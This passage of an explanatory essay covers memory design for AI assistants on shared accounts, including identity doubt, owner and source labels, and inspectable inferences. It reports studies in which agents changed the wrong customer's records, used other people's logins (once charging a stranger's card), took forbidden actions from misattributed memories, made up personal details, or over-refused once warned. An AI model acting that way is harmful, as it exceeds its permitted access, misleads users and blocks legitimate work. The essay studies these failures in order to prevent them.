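*p* > *L* / (*W* + *L*)

Here the break-even chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a detector can be wrong most of the time and still be good enough for deciding when to hold a memory. The calculation assumes that every held memory is lost, which overstates the harm of holding if later chats show whose memory it was.

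If asking a question costs 2, it is never worth asking about jazz, because holding can't cost more than 1.

Insulin is different. If the assistant wrongly believes that Ana takes it, it may blame low blood sugar when she asks why she felt faint after a run. If she has started taking insulin and the assistant has lost the memory, it may overlook low blood sugar when it should consider it. Suppose we rate the harm from either error at 20 and the burden of asking at 2. The expected harm is 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 from storing and 0.73 × 20 = 14.6 from holding, so asking is the best choice. With these ratings, asking is best whenever the chance of a co-user is between 10% and 90%.

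The same method works for disclosure. If showing a private record to the wrong person is 100 times as bad as making Ana sign in again, the assistant should require a new sign-in once the chance that a co-user is asking passes about 1%. Ana's account stays below that when there is no alert. On an account where co-users make up 40% of sessions, the chance is still about 7% without an alert, so the assistant should require a new sign-in from anyone who asks for a private record.

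### How to word the question

Ana's father types, "I take insulin before dinner. Should I skip it if I'm not eating?" The assistant should answer the question about insulin first, since he may be about to eat or skip dinner. Then it has to find out whether to remember what he wrote.

"You don't sound like Ana" is a bad way for the assistant to check who is typing. If it is her father, using the account she lent him, the assistant has accused him of sneaking onto it. If it is Ana, perhaps writing differently because she received a diagnosis that day, the assistant has told her that it took her for an intruder. The remark also reveals that the system has been comparing messages with a record of Ana's writing style.

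When an assistant is unsure who is asking, giving a reason for its doubt can be worse than giving none, because the reason may reveal private information. "Ana's records don't mention diabetes, so is this someone else?" reveals part of Ana's medical history to whoever is typing. If her father were typing, "You usually ask about pregnancy, not insulin" would reveal far more. An assistant that explains its question should use only what the person has written in the current conversation.

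A polite question can also be useless. If the assistant asks "Is this for you or someone else?", the father will truthfully answer that it is for him, and the assistant will store the insulin as Ana's. The word "you", like "User" in a stored memory, doesn't identify which person is meant.

A better version asks what to do with the information:

> "This account saves details for its owner's later chats. Should I save that you take insulin? If you're borrowing the account, choose no."

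This wording tells the father that the account has a memory, which he may not know, and lets him keep his illness private without giving a name. To Ana it reads like an ordinary question about memory. If she had written the message in the first person on her father's behalf, she would also have good reason to choose no. Trials with real users might well produce better wording, but designers should check any version by reading it once as the owner and once as the guest, to see what each would learn or feel.

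If the user answers "no", the assistant should stop using Ana's memories for the rest of the session. If the user answers "yes", the assistant can save a memory but shouldn't open her private records, because a curious co-user could also choose "yes".

### The wrong customer's account

A question helps only if the answer can show which person is asking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied a related problem in which AI agents change the wrong record because two customers share a name. They proposed that an agent should act only if it has dealt with each assumption behind the action. It can check the assumption on its own, get an answer from the user, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. If someone on Ana's account types "cancel my dentist appointment", one assumption is that Ana is typing.

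Their most realistic test used 87 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop. They gave each customer a double with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's own search tool returns only the first match. When the double came first, 13 agents changed the double's records or used its payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two newer models still did so in about one in five.

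The researchers then compared this search tool with three others. In these runs, the simulated customer knew their street and gave it if asked. The figures for the first three tools are averages over both orderings of the two customers.

| What the search returned | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
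| The first match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Agents completed 66.0% of tasks when only one customer had that name, so the last tool did not lower their completion rate. The third tool hid only the house numbers, and agents trying to find out which customer they were talking to would read out both streets. A question meant to protect the other customer could therefore reveal their street to a stranger, so its wording needs care.

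An assistant on a shared account is much like an agent whose search shows one match and hides another. It sees one login and one profile, and nothing in the account itself indicates a second person. In simpler tests, the newest models went ahead in at least 93% of runs with this kind of search. When the search reported a second match, they looked it up and never went ahead.

A general warning worked less well than that specific signal. When the newest models were told that other records might match, they mostly refused to act even when there was only one. A prompt instruction to do only what the user's words authorised had a similar effect. Where the search hid the second match, agents given this instruction were about as reluctant to act with one record as with two. So a permanent instruction such as "this account may have several users" would probably make an assistant more hesitant with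 Ana without making it much better at noticing her father. The assistant would do better if it were given specific evidence when there is any, such as "this message came from a new device".

Making actions reversible is not enough either. The researchers gave 13 agents a way to undo their actions. Of the 12 that acted despite a reported second match, 11 mentioned the doubt in at most half of those runs. On a shared account, a warning in the chat would reach the father, so a notice about a cancelled appointment has to go to Ana another way, for example on her phone.

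### Why a personal detail does not prove identity

Asking the simulated customers for a street worked because they were honest. Their answers showed which of two records they meant, but didn't prove that they were the person in the record. Zhao and colleagues note that anyone who knows the street can pass such a check, so a real system also needs authentication.

Personal questions are an especially poor test of identity within a family, because the people most likely to borrow Ana's laptop also know her address, her birthday and her first pet's name. A co-user who doesn't know the answers can look for them in her old chats, and most of the Korean interviewees who shared accounts admitted to opening other people's chats.

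Assistants may also too easily accept reassurance such as "It's me, Ana", which anyone using a shared account could type. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a search returned two matching records, but the user insisted that there was only one. Across 18 agents, that assurance raised the share of runs in which the agent went ahead from 65% to 78%.

Asking a sensible question doesn't help if the agent goes ahead after an answer that doesn't resolve it. In the shop test, the two newer models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes came after a reply that couldn't distinguish the two customers, and none came after a reply that could.

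### Published rules for models

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with many kinds of doubt, but it largely treats the user as one person. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Anyone typing into Ana's account has the authority of a user, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If Ana has asked for replies in Spanish and her father then asks for English, his instruction replaces hers, which is right for his question but wrong if it changes her settings.

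One rule does depend on who is speaking. When an agent has agreed limits for a task, such as a budget, only "the original user or developer" may approve exceeding them. On a shared account, the agent would need a way to recognise the original user, and the rule doesn't include one.

The privacy rules have a similar gap. Under them, models should treat private content as confidential when in doubt, and should normally assume that the person they are addressing is the user. These rules would help keep Ana's memories from an outside website, but not from her father, because the model would mistake him for the user.

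OpenAI's position on when to ask fits this trade-off fairly well. OpenAI says models should avoid trivial questions and make a safe guess where they can, but should ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action if it is unclear where the instruction came from. OpenAI had pasted text and corrupted web pages in mind, but the source of an instruction can also be unclear when someone borrows a laptop.

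OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do, and none concerns shared accounts. Such rules are also only a guide to how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude in *Claude's constitution*.

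### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already treats people differently based on a guess about who they are. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the topics discussed, the times of day, how the account is used and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. Topic and time of day are weak evidence of who wrote a single message, but this system can look for patterns over the life of an account.

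According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, from December 2025, ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 version when the company lacks confidence or information about someone's age. This makes sense if failing to protect a child is much worse than restricting an adult. The restrictions are also fairly mild. The account stays open, but ChatGPT may reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay.

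An adult whose account is moved into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on age information but not the document. A wrong guess about age therefore has mild consequences and the person finds out about it, but correcting it can require a photo of their face.

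OpenAI doesn't explain how its age prediction works when a parent and child share an account, but its rules suggest two likely failures. Suppose a mother lets her 14-year-old son use her account. If he uses it only occasionally, her habits will dominate the prediction and he will get the adult version. If he uses it often, the account may move to the teen version and she will lose some features. She can then verify that she is an adult, but this also removes the protections for her son. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting age on the account, even though its earlier prediction had correctly detected a teenager.

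The selfie proves that an adult was in front of the camera once, but the account keeps the adult version no matter who types next. A separate account for the son would avoid this. For other people who share an account, designers could copy the cautious default and the notice to the owner, but one successful identity check shouldn't stop the assistant from later questioning who is typing.

### Asking often or staying quiet

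An assistant that often asks who is typing gives people a chance to correct it. If it silently leaves out Ana's memories instead, she will find it forgetful and not know why, and her father will remain unaware that the account has a memory at all.

The first reason to hold a memory back without asking is that most alerts are false alarms, so most of the questions would go to Ana. For minor memories like the one about jazz, holding back after each of the 67 alerts in the earlier example would give a total penalty of 49, compared with 134 for asking and 180 for storing.

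Questions may also stop working if the assistant asks them too often. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. In the insulin example, a co-user who taps "yes" without reading creates the false memory that the question was meant to prevent. If a share *r* of co-users did this, the average loss from asking would be 2 + 5.4*r*, which is worse than storing the memory without a question once *r* passes about 63%. Asking could do further harm if the assistant then treated the false memory as confirmed.

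For ordinary memories, the better default is therefore to leave them unsaved without asking, as long as the user can see this. A small "not saved" note beside the reply, with a button to save, would let Ana correct a false alarm without interrupting her. The assistant can keep its questions for facts like insulin, where wrongly saving the fact or failing to save it could hurt someone. If guests keep answering "no" on the same account, the assistant should offer them a guest mode or their own profile instead of asking every time.

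## Storing and using memories for the right person

If an assistant isn't sure who typed something, it has to store that doubt with the fact. The record "User takes insulin" leaves out the possibility that someone else typed it.

### What a memory should contain

The table compares the faulty memory with a fuller record of the same message. The date is invented, and the 73% follows from the 27% chance of a co-user in the earlier example.

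| Field | Faulty record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | User takes insulin | Takes insulin before dinner |
| Whom it concerns | "User", which the system reads as Ana | The person typing, not yet identified |
| Who said it | Missing | The person typing, on Ana's login |
| Stated or inferred | Missing | Stated |
| Confidence | Missing | High that the person typing takes insulin; 73% that this person is Ana |
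| Date | Missing | 12 May 2026, 7:40 p.m. |
| Source conversation | Missing | Link to that evening's chat |

Besides the owner label, the fuller record has a source label that shows who gave the information, whether it was stated or inferred, and which conversation it came from.

The assistant needs separate confidence scores for the fact and the person because it can be sure of a fact but unsure whom it describes. If the record contained only "73%", the assistant might ask, "Do you take insulin?", and the father's truthful yes would raise its confidence in a false memory about Ana.

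The speaker and the owner can also be different people. If Ana asks about insulin on her father's behalf, the claim stays the same, but her father is the owner and Ana is the speaker. He didn't say it himself, so the record needs a third option besides "stated" and "inferred", such as "reported by someone else". When Ana pastes in her cousin's complaint about city life, the cousin is both owner and speaker, and the source is a message Ana shared. In Google's golf example, separate records for the observation and the inference would let the user reject "loves golf" without deleting "often at golf courses".

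The date matters because some facts stop being true sooner than others. A cold lasts about a week, while a person may take insulin for life. An age is better stored as an approximate year of birth.

The insulin record should remain a held memory until the assistant knows who it is about. It also needs an expiry date, because Ana's father never agreed to have his illness kept on file. If he replies that he is borrowing the account, the assistant should delete the record.

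Existing designs cover some of these fields. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a record that lists the people a fact mentions separately from the people in the conversation, and includes the period during which the system treats the fact as current. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a memory system from Microsoft, gives each memory an owner, a date and a setting for who may read it. But the "owner" is the user whose memory it is, so the insulin record would list Ana as its owner no matter whom it described. Neither design has a field for whether the assistant inferred the fact.

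### One store or several

Suppose the assistant works out that Ana's father was typing and saves "Ana's father takes insulin" in her profile. The memory now names the right person, so the assistant will suggest an ordinary birthday cake for Ana. But when she asks for a family dinner menu, it may suggest something suitable for a diabetic, and she will learn about his illness anyway.

An owner label shows whom a fact describes, but not who may learn it, which depends largely on who supplied it. If Ana later mentions her father's diabetes herself, the assistant can save her report and use it when she plans dinner. It shouldn't merge her report with anything her father typed, because his chat may include details he never told her, such as his dose.

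A developer can keep these memories apart by giving each person a separate store or by filtering one shared store by reader. AIM uses one store. Its search excludes other users' private memories before the language model receives anything, so privacy doesn't depend on the model withholding them. If the filter works, it gives the father the same protection as a separate store would.

In AIM, a language model decides whether each new memory is private or public, and it was right 96.0% of the time in the researchers' tests. If the model marks a health fact as public by mistake, every user can retrieve that fact. With separate stores, by contrast, a fact stays private unless somebody moves it.

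Separating users' memories completely prevents an assistant from reusing knowledge that would help everyone in a household or office. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing knowledge of how to do a task while keeping each user's preferences separate. In a family, for example, the assistant could use what it has learned about booking the local tennis court to help anyone, but use Ana's preference for playing at eight only when helping her. On a set of delivery, dining and travel tasks, sharing procedures raised average success by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points over keeping everything separate. When the agents also had other users' preferences, all four models tested did worse than with shared procedures alone.

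The safest arrangement for a household is probably a private store for each known person, a small common store for things somebody has chosen to share, and a separate store for memories held until the assistant knows whose they are. Without that third store, the assistant would file the father's message under Ana in both designs, since he is using her login.

### When memory contains someone else's login

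The most detailed evidence on owner labels comes from *Whose Credential Is It?*, the experiment on agents with a memory shared among several users. It used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change. The agents received notes from earlier sessions, some of which contained other people's passwords, but nobody was trying to trick them.

The researchers separated three events. Exposure means that another user's login reaches the model's input. Behaviour means that the agent then acts in that user's account. A change of state means that something in the account is different afterwards, such as a new order. The chance of a changed account is

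P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(change, given misuse)

The agents very often received other users' logins but rarely misused them, so a developer who measures only exposure would overestimate misuse. The shared store held 763 past logins, and the system retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, those notes included another user's login. DeepSeek Flash acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs.

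The researchers then made the mistake much easier to make by replacing one login in a memory of the current user's own logins with another person's working login. The memory's heading was "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions". Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs (80% to 94%). The other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of those 35 runs, depending on the model.

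When the memory also contained the user's own login for the app, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet.

So did the wording. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the wrong account.

| How the memory presented the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| The same, plus an instruction to use only the current user's logins | 13 | 25 |
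| Record with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Record that starts with the owner's name | 4 | 3 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 |
| Note about an earlier session "for" a named person | 0 | 1 |
| Record that starts with the wrong owner, the current user | 32 | 30 |

The two kinds of session note give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether they name the owners. Across all the models and both groups of tasks, naming the owners cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. This worked equally well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching names to usernames.

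Adding the owner's name at the end of a memory helped some models much more than others. It eliminated misuse for Grok 4.7 but barely changed it for Sonnet. Developers who add an owner label should therefore check that the model uses it, and start by putting the name at the front.

When memory contained only the current user's own logins, adding owners' names to session notes reduced the number of tasks each model completed by three to five. The note format may be part of the cause, because agents often looked up a password again after reading a session note, whether or not it had a name. They relied on records that started with the owner's name about as much as records without one. Starting records with the owner's name also kept most of the safety benefit, so that format looks like the better choice.

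The last row of the table matters most for a shared account. When the label wrongly named the current user as the owner, the agents misused the login about as often as they did with no label. The paper recommends taking the owner's name from an authenticated session. That works when everyone has their own login, but Ana's father is typing in Ana's session, so this rule would label his insulin as hers. The system needs to be able to label the owner "unknown" instead. The study did not test how models treat that label, but they readily used records with no owner label, so it is safer to keep unidentified records out of the model's input.

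Adding a note's owner later is harder. A language model with a list of all the users identified the owner of 69% of unlabelled notes, but none of those where the username was a phone number. A note such as "Takes insulin before dinner" contains even less information about whose it is.

Owner labels are also less reliable when the prompt doesn't identify the current user. Agents misused owner-labelled notes in 9 of 95 runs without the line introducing the user, compared with 1 of 390 runs with it. On a shared account, a prompt that begins "You are talking to Ana" could undo the benefit of accurate labels when someone else is using the account.

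These errors can be hard to notice. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's login and still passed AppWorld's official check. One agent bought the earbuds its user asked for, but charged them to a stranger's saved card.

The low rate of misuse under ordinary retrieval is less reassuring for personal facts than for passwords. A password does no harm until the agent uses it, but the assistant can reveal an illness just by adjusting a recipe. The study also didn't count reading as a change of state, although most of the misuse in Gmail was reading someone else's mail.

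### People with the same name

A name is a poor label for a memory's owner when two people have the same name. If Ana has a brother and a colleague who are both called Sam, "Sam is allergic to nuts" could describe either.

Deng and Sinchaisri measured how often this kind of confusion reaches the model. They built a set of 1,200 requests, each containing a user's unfinished message, such as "the standup with Alex is at". A memory system then retrieved up to six facts to help complete the message. In 12.1% of cases, those facts included one about a different person with the same first name. Often the correct fact was at the top of the list and the fact about the wrong person was further down, so checking only the top result would have missed the problem.

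A strict filter that kept only facts about the person in the conversation removed these errors, but it let through just 2.0% of the facts that users needed about anyone else. If Ana asked her assistant what to buy Sam while she was writing to her mother, the filter would almost always remove the facts about Sam that the assistant needed.

A scoring rule did better. It gives each possible Sam points for taking part in the conversation, for a strong link in memory to a participant, and for a recent mention. The system keeps facts about the Sam with the most points. This reduced the errors from 12.1% to 3.2% while still finding 98.5% of the facts about other people.

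The rule failed on LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations in which some speakers share a first name. When all ten conversations were in one store, 54.3% of the prompts for questions about those speakers contained a fact from a namesake's conversation. Filtering by participant lowered this to 30.1%. The scoring rule couldn't help because the store listed two different men as "john", so there was only one John to choose.

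The assistant should give each person a separate identifier when it writes a memory, and treat the name as a description. Ana's profile could hold "person 4: Sam, brother" and "person 9: Sam, colleague". If she mentions a Sam and the context doesn't show which one, the assistant should leave the memory unassigned until it finds out.

A missing fact causes errors here, as a missing login did in AppWorld. Deng and Sinchaisri tested 60 requests where the store held a namesake's details but not the correct answer. Every method without a rule for giving up returned the namesake's details. If Ana asks when she last had an eye test and the store has only the date of her father's, the assistant should retrieve nothing.

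Owner labels also matter when the system updates a fact. Many systems file each fact under a person and a property, such as "Ana, age", and retire the old value when a new one arrives. A co-user's age can then replace the owner's, which could happen in the Adaptive Friend Agent. In a simulation that misfiled 5% of updates, 6.1% of requests lost the correct current value. Failing to recognise an update is usually less harmful, because the old and new values both remain visible. A system that is unsure whether two facts belong to the same person should therefore keep both.

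### How a summary loses its source

An assistant can label memories correctly and then lose the labels when it merges those memories into a profile. It can easily summarise "Ana's cousin wrote that he wants to leave the city" as "wants to leave the city", and then record that as "User wants to leave the city".

Memory systems can also misattribute the assistant's own suggestions to the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a conversation in which an assistant recommends audiobooks read by their authors. The user ignores this and asks when their passport expires. The memory system LangMem then records the recommendation as the user's preference. In another case, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically, and the user never agreed. When memory contained only the offer, agents booked them anyway.

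In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is by writing 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly. In the other, the same claim comes only from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The researchers then had language models condense each conversation into memories, testing seven models with seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems.

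In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims gained a status that their source didn't justify. For example, a report about the user became a fact, or a suggestion became a decision. The remaining combination avoided the error by saving none of these claims.

On average, the memory writers gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unadopted claims. They left out 74.0% entirely, so they misrepresented about two thirds of the claims they kept. A system can therefore score well on this test just by leaving out many claims.

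When the researchers only marked the claim as something to keep, the memory writers misrepresented 55.8% of all unadopted claims. This fell to 9.9% when the researchers also asked them to record the speaker, the degree of certainty and whether the user had agreed, and they kept almost as many claims.

The lost sources affected what agents did later. When memories had no source information, agents took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding permitted action in 49.4%, so they were acting on the claim regardless of where it came from. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label showing what the memory could justify lowered them to 5.8%, and using both lowered them to 2.7%.

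A system that assigned these labels automatically from the original conversations cut forbidden actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of permitted tasks completed went from 139 to 140. This strongly supports storing the source in its own field instead of relying on the wording of a sentence to preserve it.

However, these labels depend on the role of whoever supplied the claim. Any user message counts as authorised, which would include everything Ana's father types. Source labels can stop the assistant from treating a cousin's email as Ana's opinion, but the system still needs a separate owner label because source labels don't show whether Ana was typing.

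### Details that nobody supplied

Sometimes an assistant's memory is something it made up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for personal writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model then compared every claim about the person with the three facts.

Between 35% and 49% of the claims lacked adequate support, depending on the model. Some were stereotypes, such as a minimalist flat for a software engineer, but most were made up. The rate was 27% for choosing a birthday gift and 58% for describing a home. Nobody can describe a home from three unrelated facts, so these figures partly reflect the tasks and aren't estimates of how many stored memories are false.

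An assistant shouldn't build its user model from its own drafts. If Ana asks for a reference letter and the assistant's draft praises her for mentoring junior colleagues, a memory writer that reads the whole conversation could save that as part of her career history.

The same models were much more careful when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer and give their evidence. The judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences as incorrect. This suggests that assistants should make inferences about users in a separate step that requires evidence, although this rate and the earlier one come from different tasks.

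Stored inferences can pile up. In a small trial with two invented people, models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told models to retain earlier entries, so the trial exaggerates the growth, but the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because later evidence contradicted it.

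Each inference should therefore link to the memories behind it. If the assistant later corrects the insulin record, it can also remove whatever it inferred from that record.

Sun and colleagues recommend marking whether each memory is something the user stated, an inference with evidence, or something the model generated without evidence. They also found that models that reported the fewest unsupported claims in their own answers tended to make the most, though with only 12 models this pattern is uncertain. Within a single model, self-assessment was a reasonable guide to which answers contained more unsupported claims. An assistant can use confidence scores to decide which of its inferences to check first, but it shouldn't treat an inference as fact because its score is high.

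### Choosing memories for an answer

A correct memory can still produce a bad answer. Suppose Ana, who is vegetarian, asks for a birthday dinner idea for her friend Maya, who loves steak. An assistant that suggests mushroom risotto has chosen Maya's meal based on Ana's diet.

To avoid this, the assistant should work out who is asking, then whom the answer is for, and then whether each remaining memory applies.

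| Message on Ana's account | Who is asking | Whom the answer is for | What to use from Ana's memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I cook tonight?" | Ana | Ana | Her diet |
| "Plan a birthday dinner for Maya. She loves steak." | Ana | Maya | Her budget, but not her diet |
| "Find a restaurant for me and Maya." | Ana | Both of them | Her diet and her budget |
| "I take insulin before dinner. Should I skip it if I'm not eating?" | Her father | Her father | Nothing |
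| "What would Ana like for her birthday?" | Her father | Ana | Only what she has agreed to share |

The assistant should identify who is asking before it searches for relevant memories, because the person's identity determines which memories it may open. In the last row, the most relevant memories are Ana's private ones. An assistant that searched for relevant memories first would find her complaints about last year's present and might pass them on to the man who chose it. If the assistant can't tell who is asking, it should leave personal memories out.

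An answer can also be for more than one person. Maya will eat the dinner, but Ana will pay for it and perhaps cook it, so Ana's budget and the size of her oven still matter. Her diet matters too if she plans to eat with Maya. If the message doesn't make this clear, asking "Will you be eating too?" is more useful than guessing.

In the last step, the assistant decides how much weight to give each memory. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models sort a user's preferences into those that dominate the answer, those that support it and those that have no role. Ana's vegetarian diet should dominate when she cooks for herself, support the choice of a restaurant for two and have no role in Maya's steak dinner.

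The assistant needs to take the same care when it saves memories from a request made for someone else. In the jasmine tea test from *HabitusMem*, the user said they liked the tea before buying some for a sister. The answer key still treats jasmine tea as a wrong suggestion when the user asks what to buy for themselves, which seems too strict, as the paper acknowledges. The gift is evidence about the sister's taste and doesn't cancel what the user said about their own. A good memory system would store both facts, each under the person it describes.

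### How well models leave memories out

Current evidence suggests that language models often get this last step wrong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question and a list of memories about the user, some of which were irrelevant to the question. In the median model, an irrelevant memory noticeably damaged the answer in 53% of cases. In a second test, the questions were neutral but the memories contained the user's strong or mistaken opinions, and the median failure rate was 97.8%.

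These rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. The models are also about a year old or more. Even so, they differed widely. GPT-5.2 used irrelevant memories in its answers in 4% of cases, while one version of Qwen3 did so in 91%.

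In one group of failures, which closely resembles Maya's dinner, the user asks about another person and the model gives that person the user's own traits. In one example, a user wants ideas for a punk musician in a comic book. The memories describe the user as a corporate brand strategist who collects typewriters and worries about having sold out, and models gave the musician these traits. The average failure rate for such cases was 45.1%, though there were only 19 of them.

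The results on opinions also matter for shared accounts. If the assistant has stored the cousin's views as Ana's, it may favour those views when she asks a neutral question. If her father is typing, he may get answers shaped by Ana's opinions without knowing that she holds them.

AI assistants can bring personal details into their answers even when the question has nothing to do with anyone's identity. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that included general knowledge and arithmetic, and found that personal context worsened irrelevant personalisation by 45.9% on average.

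A developer can tell the model to be careful. One prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tried includes the rule "Tailor recommendations to the subject of the query, not the user asking." It is a good rule, but the prompt worked mainly on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers didn't test the rule on its own.

The developer can also give the model fewer memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose meaning was very close to the question, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero. But failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% of the cases that needed one. Using a second language model to choose the memories had a smaller effect on both. It reduced irrelevant-memory failures to 31% and raised failures to make full use of helpful memories from 19% to 27%.

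Similarity is a poor guide to whom a memory is about. "Ana is vegetarian" and "plan a steak dinner for Maya" both concern food, so a similarity search on the dinner request may well retrieve the memory about Ana, which the assistant should ignore.

Hu and colleagues tested most directly whether labels are enough at this stage. In one version of their system, agents received other users' preferences along with the current user's. Each preference was labelled with its source, and the prompt told agents not to let other users' preferences override the current user's. With this setup, agents had clearly applied another person's preference in 3.45% of the service tasks they failed and 3.38% of the coding tasks they failed.

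The rates behind those averages varied widely between models. In the coding tasks, the rate was 0.33% for DeepSeek and 10.69% for Gemma. The counts are also conservative, because the researchers included a case only if a model judged it to be misuse all three times. Labels and instructions therefore prevent many mistakes but can't guarantee that a model will keep two people's tastes separate.

The version with labels also reserved seven of the ten places in the prompt for the current user's preferences. When the researchers dropped this rule and ranked everyone's preferences by similarity to the task, the current user's preferences filled fewer than two places on average, and performance fell. A memory system should therefore use ordinary code to select memories by person before searching them by topic, and before the language model sees any memories.

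## Whether to show people what has been inferred about them

Ana would see immediately that "User takes insulin" is false of her, but software that only compares memories with chats couldn't detect the error. This is a strong reason for an assistant to show people what it has stored about them, especially what it has inferred, because people have some idea of what they have typed over the years but none of what the assistant has concluded from it. On a shared account, however, showing Ana this memory would also reveal to her that her father is ill.

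### The case for showing inferences

In the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, began to argue for scrutable user models, which the people they describe can inspect, understand and correct. Her toolkit, called um, stored each conclusion about a user with the evidence for it, such as something the user had said or a program had observed. A user who disagreed with a conclusion could look up that evidence.

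Some inferences are unwelcome because they are right. An assistant might correctly infer from Ana's late-night questions that her marriage is in trouble, and she might not want it to keep that inference. Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed people inferences that a language model had drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Whether people accepted an inference depended on its content, how the model had made it, whether the platform kept it and whether it was passed on. They also wanted different kinds of control, from preventing an inference to correcting it or limiting its use. People can make these choices about an inference only if they have seen it.

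Showing people these inferences also helps them decide how far to trust the assistant. If Ana sees that it has her diet right and her job wrong, she can rely on its recipes and be wary of its career advice. Limited evidence suggests that hidden memory reduces trust. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos (2025) in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when they couldn't see the memory and raised it when they could.

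Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest that regulators require memory that users can inspect and edit. Developers already have some incentive to offer this because it makes products easier to use, but without a rule they could remove it for convenience or under market pressure. The rule would also stop them from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu.

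### What users ask for

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and giving it to the model.) Several interviewees were uneasy about inferences, and one compared the experience to "running naked". They wanted to know "what is inferred based on the information" and to be able to delete it. One also wanted to see the "confidence or accuracy" of any inference about private matters. Another complained that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memories it had used in an answer.

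Most of the people who expressed these wishes had little idea how memory worked. Two believed it lasted for only a single conversation, and one was unsure whether there was a memory function. The interviewee who complained about ChatGPT's reports had never opened the page for managing memories. All 18 interviewees were between 19 and 27, and most were highly educated. We can therefore use the interviews to learn what people might want from a display, but not how many would use one.

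A confidence figure could easily mislead. If the page shows "Takes insulin: 73%", Ana may read this as the chance that she has diabetes, when it is the chance that she was the person typing. Evidence is easier to check than a percentage, which is a good reason to follow Kay's design. If the page shows "Runs marathons, guessed from four chats about training", Ana can open those chats and see whether she was asking for herself or for her sister.

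### Discomfort, overload and false reassurance

Seeing a machine's guesses about you can be unpleasant. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat interface that displays a model's running guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Five of the 19 people who tried it described the experience as uncomfortable. One participant imagined a man whose friends tease him for being feminine, and who then finds that the chatbot takes him for a woman.

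Hiding a guess doesn't stop the assistant from acting on it, though. One woman who had felt misunderstood by the chatbot still said of its guesses, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Participants rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.11 out of 7 on average. Most were students or researchers with a technical background, so they were probably more curious than the average user. A developer can reduce discomfort by putting the guesses on a page that people choose to open, instead of beside every message. If a guess would upset many people who saw it, the developer should ask whether the assistant needs to make it.

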